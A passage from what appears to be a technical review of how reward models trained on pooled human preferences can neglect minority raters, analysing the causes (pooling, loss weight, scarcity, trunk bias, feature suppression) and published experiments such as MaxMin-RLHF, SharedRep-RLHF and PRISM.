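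Pooling annotators' preferences can even lead a model to favour a reply that none of them wants. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulated two annotators who liked their coffee at different temperatures. The model trained on their pooled preferences learned to serve both lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoyed.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

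Feature suppression is only one of five possible causes of neglect, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Designs exposed | What would reveal it | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling into one score | Pooled scores; quality scores, whether or not the trunk is frozen; group scores if a later step merges them | Adding the rater's group as an input improves predictions, with the same trunk | A score for each group and a fair rule for using the scores |
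| Small loss weight | Designs that train the trunk jointly | The preference returns when the same examples count for more | Averaging each head's loss over its own examples; longer training |
| Too few examples | All, especially group scores | A model trained on the minority alone keeps improving with more examples | More comparisons from more people |
| Feature missing from the pretrained trunk | Frozen trunks most; jointly trained ones if preference data are scarce | A classifier can't decode the feature before preference training begins | A different trunk, or enough data to teach it the feature |
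| Suppression in the jointly trained trunk | Designs that train shared layers | Joint training makes the feature harder to decode, and removing the majority's labels restores it | More shared units, or separate layers for the minority's score |

The test for pooling requires knowing who made each judgement, which many datasets don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a substitute. Their model gives each reply a distribution of scores, with mean μ and variance s², and they calculate

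r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[s²])

A low value means that much of the variation comes from something other than the reply. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined, so the measure detected the mixing of two objectives. But it doesn't distinguish real disagreement between groups from careless rating. Asking the same people to judge the same replies twice would help separate the two.

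In a jointly trained model, a small loss weight and suppression can both leave the minority's feature weak in the trunk. An experimenter can tell them apart by deleting the majority's labels while keeping the minority's loss weight at, say, 0.1. If the feature returns, the majority's training was suppressing it. If it stays weak, the small loss weight is enough to explain its weakness, through weight decay or early stopping. Neither problem affects ArmoRM's 19 scores while the trunk is frozen, because linear regression fits each score separately.

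For scarcity, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, cite a bound on the error of a group's score that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In a 90:10 split, the minority's bound is three times as wide as the majority's, other things being equal. The number of people matters as well. In the bound that Barreto and colleagues derive, the main term is proportional to

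√((V_within/n + V_between)/m)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, V_within is the variance of the loss within a rater's comparisons and V_between is the variance of the average loss across raters. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 comparisons from ten people give a value about seven times as large as one comparison from each of 1,000 people. A few very active raters are therefore a poor substitute for a broad sample of the minority.

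The pretrained trunk also continues to influence a reward model's preferences after training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on the same data with the same settings. They then scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then stabilised. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, but this didn't close the gap between either model and a third one, Qwen.

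These results show that preference training may fail to override the trunk's initial leanings. They don't show that a feature was missing, since both trunks could evidently distinguish "love" from "freedom". A minority that supplies a tenth of the comparisons contributes 100,000 only if the dataset contains a million. The researchers trained through rank-32 adapters, which limit how much the trunk can change, so full training might need fewer comparisons.

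The cause would be easier to narrow down by trying to decode the minority's feature from three trunks: the pretrained trunk, one trained on the minority's data alone, and the jointly trained one. If only the jointly trained trunk lacks the feature, the likely causes are suppression and a small loss weight. If all three lack it, the minority's data were insufficient to add it to the pretrained trunk. If all three carry it, the problem lies in the head or in the pooling. These cases can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, for example, models trained on both objectives often did worse than models trained on one, and several of the five causes could explain that result.

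### Opposite tastes and different features

Suppression requires the minority's preference to depend on a feature that the majority doesn't use. Suppose the majority likes long replies and the minority likes short ones, and each group has its own head. A trunk with a single unit for length works for both, because one head can give the unit a positive weight and the other a negative one. In Wu, Zhang and Ré's matrix for linear networks, the labels enter twice, so reversing their sign leaves the matrix unchanged. The majority's data also help the minority by training the trunk to measure length. If the groups share one score instead, pooling rather than suppression overrides the minority's preference.

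Many real disagreements seem to be of this kind. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues extracted readable features from seven preference datasets and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. The prompts differed between datasets, so not all of these reversals come from differences between raters. But in another dataset, giving individual annotators their own weights on a shared list of features improved predictions of their choices. Each list had only 32 features, so the method could easily miss one that matters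 to a few people.

Mukherjee and colleagues used a case in which the groups do need different features, because the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants concise ones. With separate heads and a shared layer that is too narrow, training can drop the conciseness feature, as it dropped x₂ in the earlier linear example.

A pooled score behaves differently. Let x₁ be +1 if reply A is more positive and −1 if B is, and let x₂ do the same for conciseness. Suppose the two are independent, 90% of raters choose by x₁ and 10% by x₂, and everyone follows their own feature 95% of the time. Raters then choose A 95% of the time when both features favour it, and 86% of the time when only x₁ does. The gap that fits these choices is

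g = 2.38x₁ + 0.56x₂

The model uses both features, so between two equally positive replies it scores the more concise one higher. The majority's preference overrides the minority's only when the features conflict. This suggests testing a pooled model by holding the majority's feature fixed and varying the minority's. If the score doesn't change, the model has lost the minority's feature or never learned to use it, rather than just giving the majority's feature more weight.

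In this example, learning x₁ doesn't starve x₂ of gradient. When the weight on x₂ is zero, the size of its slope is 0.045 whatever the weight on x₁, because the features are independent. The slope for x₁ starts at 0.405, nine times as large, because nine times as many raters use that feature. Gradient starvation occurs if positive replies are usually also concise.

Pooling can also keep a feature out of the trunk when no other feature competes with it. If half the raters like long replies and half dislike them, their slopes cancel and training doesn't push the model to learn length. Barreto and colleagues may have seen this effect. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a reply. After training a pooled model, they refitted its last layer on ten comparisons from a new rater, and it predicted that rater's choices no better than before. A model trained with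 the raters' identities reached about 70% accuracy. They concluded that pooled training hadn't captured the features behind individual tastes. But ten comparisons may also be too few to refit a whole layer, and the other model had to fit only 32 weights. Cancellation is a minor problem when the minority is small, since with a 90:10 split the initial slope is still 80% as large as it would be if everyone agreed.

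### What a frozen trunk rules out

Freezing the trunk prevents suppression while the heads are learning, because no head can change the features that the others receive. But freezing can't add a feature that the trunk already lacks. ArmoRM's trunk came from an earlier pooled reward model, whose training could have suppressed a feature before Wang and colleagues froze the trunk.

The same trunk also carried information that the pooled score had not used well. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the earlier model scored 83.6 and ArmoRM scored 89.0. The trunk was identical, so the gain must have come from new heads that used its information better. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly retrained only the last layer of image networks. RewardBench doesn't separate results by group of raters, so the gain is little evidence about how well ArmoRM captures minority preferences.

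In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a shared encoder on simulated robots' movements, without preference labels, to predict how the robot's state would change next. They then froze the encoder and fitted a reward head for each cluster of users with similar tastes. This kept one group's preferences from suppressing another's in the encoder, which was a problem in earlier preference training. The encoder might still lack a feature that people care about if that feature doesn't help to predict movement.

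Suppression can still occur when the language model is frozen, if a trainable shared layer sits on top of it. Mukherjee and colleagues add such a layer with K features and compute each group's score as a weighted mix of them. If K is too small, the layer can drop the minority's feature even though the language model still represents it. In their formal model the weights can't be negative, so even opposite preferences about a single attribute require two of the K features.

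## What experiments on reward models have found

Experiments on reward models usually record which replies a model prefers, not what its trunk represents. They can rule out some of the five causes of neglect, but they rarely distinguish suppression from the others.

### One score for two groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* simulated two groups comparing film reviews. The majority, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, preferred the review that a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority preferred the shorter one. The researchers trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons, starting from GPT-2, a small language model. They then used the reward model's scores to train GPT-2 to write reviews. The resulting reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

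Suppression is possible here because the two groups need different features, but pooling alone could also have produced these reviews. Comparing the reward model's scores for equally positive reviews of different lengths would show whether the model had kept conciseness as a feature.

A second experiment used a larger language model, Tulu2-7B, and measured the reward model's own accuracy. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters. One group wanted answers that an elementary school child could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow.

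| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the minority's loss occurred as the ratio of majority to minority rose from 1:1 to 2:1. This is the expected result of pooling, because the two groups have opposite preferences and a pooled score matches the larger group's preference even if that group is only slightly larger.

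Pooling does not explain the last column. When the groups disagree about a pair of replies, the model is right for exactly one of them. If both groups judge the same kinds of pairs, pooling should shift accuracy from one group to the other without changing the average. Instead, the minority lost 28 points and the majority gained 5. Either the model got worse at pairs on which the groups agree, or the groups judged different kinds of pairs and the model was trained on too few of the minority's. Suppression could also contribute. Testing for it would require training a baseline on the minority's comparisons alone and examining the trunk.

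*MaxMin-RLHF* also proves that pooling must harm a distinctive group. The weights of the pooled score differ from those of the group's own ideal score by at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D)

where η is the group's share of the data and D is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far their choices differ. Reducing a group's share from 50% to 10% makes this minimum 1.8 times as large. The proof assumes unlimited data and a score that is linear in fixed features. Training can't remove a fixed feature, so the theorem describes pooling and has no bearing on suppression.

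The proposed remedy gives each group its own reward model, then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. To sort raters without knowing who belongs to which group, the researchers start with two reward models, assign each rater to the one that better predicts their choices, retrain both models on their assigned raters, and repeat. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted all the simulated raters correctly.

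Chatbots trained this way beat the original Tulu model in 56% to 60% of comparisons when judged by the second group's standards. Chatbots trained on a pooled score with a 10:1 split won 45% to 46%. The separate reward models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so a fairer comparison is with pooled training at 1:1, which won 52% to 54%.

### Separate scores and scarce comparisons

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with a separate score for each group and made the minority smaller. The minority's results worsened as its share of the data fell, and it needed about 20% to nearly match the majority. Because the majority's comparisons don't affect the training of the minority's score, neither pooling nor suppression can explain the decline, so scarcity is the likely cause.

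They tested their remedy, the small shared layer described earlier that learns from everyone's comparisons, on film reviews with different groups. The majority wanted only short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positivity and 30% to shortness. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, sharing the layer raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687. At 20%, the score rose from 0.673 to 0.725. A writer trained on the true scores reached 0.808.

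The published scores can also be used to estimate which feature improved. The majority's score measures only shortness, so subtracting 30% of it from the minority's score and dividing the result by 0.7 gives the positivity score. This assumes that both averages come from the same reviews and use the same measure of shortness.

| Minority's share | Shortness, separate | Shortness, shared layer | Positivity, separate | Positivity, shared layer |
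|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

At a 1% share, about three quarters of the minority's gain came from shortness, which the majority also wanted. Positivity, which only the minority wanted, improved slightly at the smaller shares and fell slightly at 20%. These results fit the linear models of multi-task learning, in which sharing mainly helps with features that other tasks also need. There is no sign that the shared layer dropped positivity altogether.

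In the accompanying theory, Mukherjee and colleagues derive a stronger result, a bound in which the error of every group's score shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, instead of the number from that group. Taken literally, the bound would guarantee an accurate score for a group that supplied a single comparison, provided other people supplied enough. That can't be right for a feature only this group cares about, since other people's choices contain no information about it.

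In a second test, the replies were solutions to school maths problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted elaborate, step-by-step reasoning. With a 5% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288. With larger minorities, sharing lowered the score, from 0.317 to 0.277 at 15% and from 0.296 to 0.270 at 20%.

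If the shared layer distorted the minority's feature, sharing would start to hurt once the minority had enough examples of its own, which would produce this pattern. But the scores are erratic. The separate model did better with a 1% minority (0.239) than with a 5% one, which a shortage of examples can't explain, so differences of this size may be variation between training runs.

Varying the width of the shared layer is a more direct test, because a layer that is too narrow should harm the minority most. On film reviews, the widest layer highlighted in the results, with 32 features, gave the minority its best score at both 1% and 20%. On the maths problems, 8 and 16 features did about equally well. On chatbot dialogue, two features were best for the minority. These results show no consistent effect of width. The underlying language model was frozen, so the experiments could only have detected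 suppression in the added layer.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* updated every weight in training, so one objective could have suppressed the other's features in the language model itself. It trained 54 reward models, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a newer family of small models. Each starting model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness comparisons, or on both, with three random seeds for each combination. Every reward model outputs a single score, so a model trained on both sets has to use that score for both objectives.

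The models trained on one objective provide the single-task baseline that most studies of reward models lack. Each model was tested on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on. The smallest SmolLM2 reached 70% accuracy when trained on helpfulness alone, 71% on harmlessness alone and 64% on both. The largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 75%, 74% and 73%. Training on both objectives therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points in the small model and about 1 point in the large one.

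Greater capacity could explain the improvement. A larger model may also be better at inferring from the prompt whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, which would reduce the harm from pooling. Size did not help in GPT-2, where the drop from mixing was 5, 4 and 6 points from the smallest model to the largest.

The researchers also ran the models on 25 tests from public benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for some of the most revealing ones. In each of these, the model chooses between two replies, so guessing would score 50%.

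| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy instructions | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial instructions | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The mixed models lost very little helpfulness. They averaged 50.4% on the 17 helpfulness tests, compared with 51.3% for the helpfulness-only models and 43.9% for the harmlessness-only models. On the eight harmlessness tests, they scored 60.6%, compared with 30.5% and 70.8% respectively.

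The adversarial test pairs a good reply with one that is only superficially helpful. Harmlessness training seems to teach a model to recognize the bad reply, and adding helpfulness data seems to remove that ability, which at first looks like a clear case of suppression. The test set has only 46 pairs, but two larger adversarial sets gave similar results. The researchers suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive replies.

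The results on easy instructions suggest that the harmlessness-only models' success on adversarial pairs may not reflect skill. The easy test pairs replies from GPT-4 Turbo with replies from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and the harmlessness-only models scored the worse reply higher 82% of the time. They may simply give lower scores to replies that look eager and thorough, which would produce good results on adversarial pairs and bad results on ordinary ones. The helpfulness-only models show the reverse pattern. If this explanation is right, the mixed models lost no skill. They learned opposite preferences about the same feature, and the one from helpfulness training had more influence on their single score.

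The amount of data for each objective could have determined which one the mixed models favoured. The paper reports a total of 161,000 comparisons but not the number for each objective. If more of them concerned helpfulness, the models would lean towards it for that reason alone.

Results on XSTest are evidence against a general loss of harmlessness features. XSTest mixes requests that a chatbot should refuse with innocent ones that contain alarming words. The helpfulness-only models favoured answering nearly everything and the harmlessness-only models favoured refusing nearly everything, so each was right about half the time when averaged over the two kinds of request. The mixed models were right 75% of the time, so training on both objectives taught them to distinguish the two kinds of request, which training on either objective alone had not.

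The mixed models did much worse than the harmlessness-only models on dangerous requests. This does not by itself show that they were worse at recognising danger, because a model that always prefers refusals would score perfectly on the same test without recognising any.

The researchers use a measure they call behavioural retention to summarise how much mixing hurts performance. This is the fraction of comparisons the mixed model gets right, among those that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which they interpret as limited transfer.

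These numbers exaggerate the loss. When two models have opposite preferences, one of them is right about almost every pair, so retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy, which was 0.50 and 0.61. On the adversarial test, retention was 0.24. If the two single-objective models were never right about the same pair, a perfect copy of the helpfulness-only model would also have a retention of 0.24 (20.7 divided by 86.2), even though it had lost nothing that model learned.

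Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss produces smaller gaps whenever labels conflict, so weaker scores are a sign of pooling, not of a missing feature.

### Evidence from inside the models

In the same study, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on each objective's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. However, the models began as copies of the same language model, in which some neurons are already more active than others, so part of the overlap may predate preference training.

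The shared neurons contributed most to the mixed models' accuracy. Setting their activity to zero reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while zeroing the neurons specific to one objective reduced it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is twice as large as either of the others, because the two sets are equal in size and overlap by 50%, but this explains only some of the difference, not most of it.

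In the single-objective models, removing the harmlessness neurons lowered scores on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly improved helpfulness. Removing the helpfulness neurons lowered scores on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised scores on harmlessness tests by about 5. The researchers conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own objective and inhibits the other.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that removing the neurons made the scores noisier. On all 17 tests from RewardBench, which compare two replies at a time, the removal moved average accuracy towards 50% in both kinds of single-objective model. Any damage that made scores noisier would have this effect, so it would improve a model that is right about innocent requests only 6% of the time.

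In the last experiment, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They counted +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, so the conflict is clear only for harmlessness.

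They take this as evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons. That may be true, but most of the selected neurons are in the last third of the layers, close to the score, and may encode the model's overall rating of a reply more than any property of the reply. Two models that rate a reply in opposite ways would then push the mixed model in opposite directions, even if its earlier layers still represented every feature.

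These results rule out two of the five causes. The single-objective models learned to separate the replies, so the pretrained trunks could support both objectives. Each mixed model also saw all the comparisons that its single-objective counterparts saw, so scarcity can't explain its losses. The remaining causes are pooling, a small loss weight for one objective, and suppression. It would help distinguish among these to tell the model which objective each rater was judging, and to decode a property such as the danger of a request from the mixed and single-objective trunks.

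Interference between helpfulness and harmlessness also does not show that a reward model neglects a minority, because these are objectives rather than groups of people. A closer test would vary the minority's share and the difficulty of its feature separately, then look for the feature in the trunk. None of the studies discussed here does this. The planted-feature experiments suggest controlling for frequency, since rare features can explain less variance even when a network has learned them perfectly.

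### Several heads on one trained trunk

If joint training generally suppressed features, reward models with several heads should do worse than models trained for one purpose. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. They compared their joint model, described earlier, with models trained on only the pooled comparisons or only the quality ratings. For the quality heads, they averaged the ratings into one score. These are the results on RewardBench:

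| Language model and data | Quality heads, trained alone | Quality heads, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger datasets | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller datasets | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger datasets | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller datasets | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The pooled score improved too. With Gemma, it rose from 68.2 to 72.8 on the larger datasets and from 64.2 to 71.0 on the smaller ones.

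Some of this gain may come from extra data, because the joint models learned from both datasets and each baseline learned from only one. Averages can also hide losses, and on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, joint training lowered the quality heads' accuracy in two of the four settings, from 50.0 to 48.3 and from 65.1 to 61.0. Averaging the ratings also makes it impossible to tell whether one quality declined while the others improved.

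The more important limit is that the objectives mostly agreed. Raters tend to prefer replies that are correct and coherent, so the pooled score and the ratings need many of the same features. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the ratings, taken together, are positively correlated with the pooled score. A minority whose preferences conflict with the pooled score violates that assumption. The experiment is good evidence that compatible objectives can share a trained trunk without general harm, but it doesn't show what happens to a preference that few people hold.

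### Length, tone and flattery

The features most likely to crowd out others in a reward model are probably those that are easy to learn and happen to match most raters' choices. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If better replies are usually longer, a model that learns to reward length could fail to learn the features that made those replies better.

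Their remedy, PRISM, changes the loss in two ways. It first measures how alike two replies are in the suspected shortcuts:

K = Σ αⱼ exp(−‖Φⱼ(A) − Φⱼ(B)‖²/ωⱼ²)

Here Φⱼ measures shortcut j, such as length, ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. K is 1 when the replies match in every shortcut and close to 0 when they differ greatly. If g is the score of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, the loss for the pair becomes

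log(1 + e^(−(g − λK)))

where λ sets the strength of the correction. A pair that matches in length and tone therefore needs a larger gap before the model stops learning from it. With g = 2 and λ = 1, the slope of the loss is 0.27 for a matching pair and 0.12 for a very different one. The matching pairs are the ones in which length and tone can't explain the rater's choice, so the change preserves the error that would drive learning of other features.

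The second change penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut across a batch of replies. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on data unlike their training data, and that chatbots trained with those models relied less on shortcuts.

Weakening an easy feature may have produced these gains by letting the model learn other features. But the model may have already learned those features and simply given them more weight, as happened when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of image networks.

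PRISM also needs a list of shortcuts in advance, and it treats everything on the list as an error for everyone. Length is on that list, but the minority in the first film-review experiment asked only for short reviews. A reward model for that group should correlate strongly with length, and the penalty would push it to ignore length.
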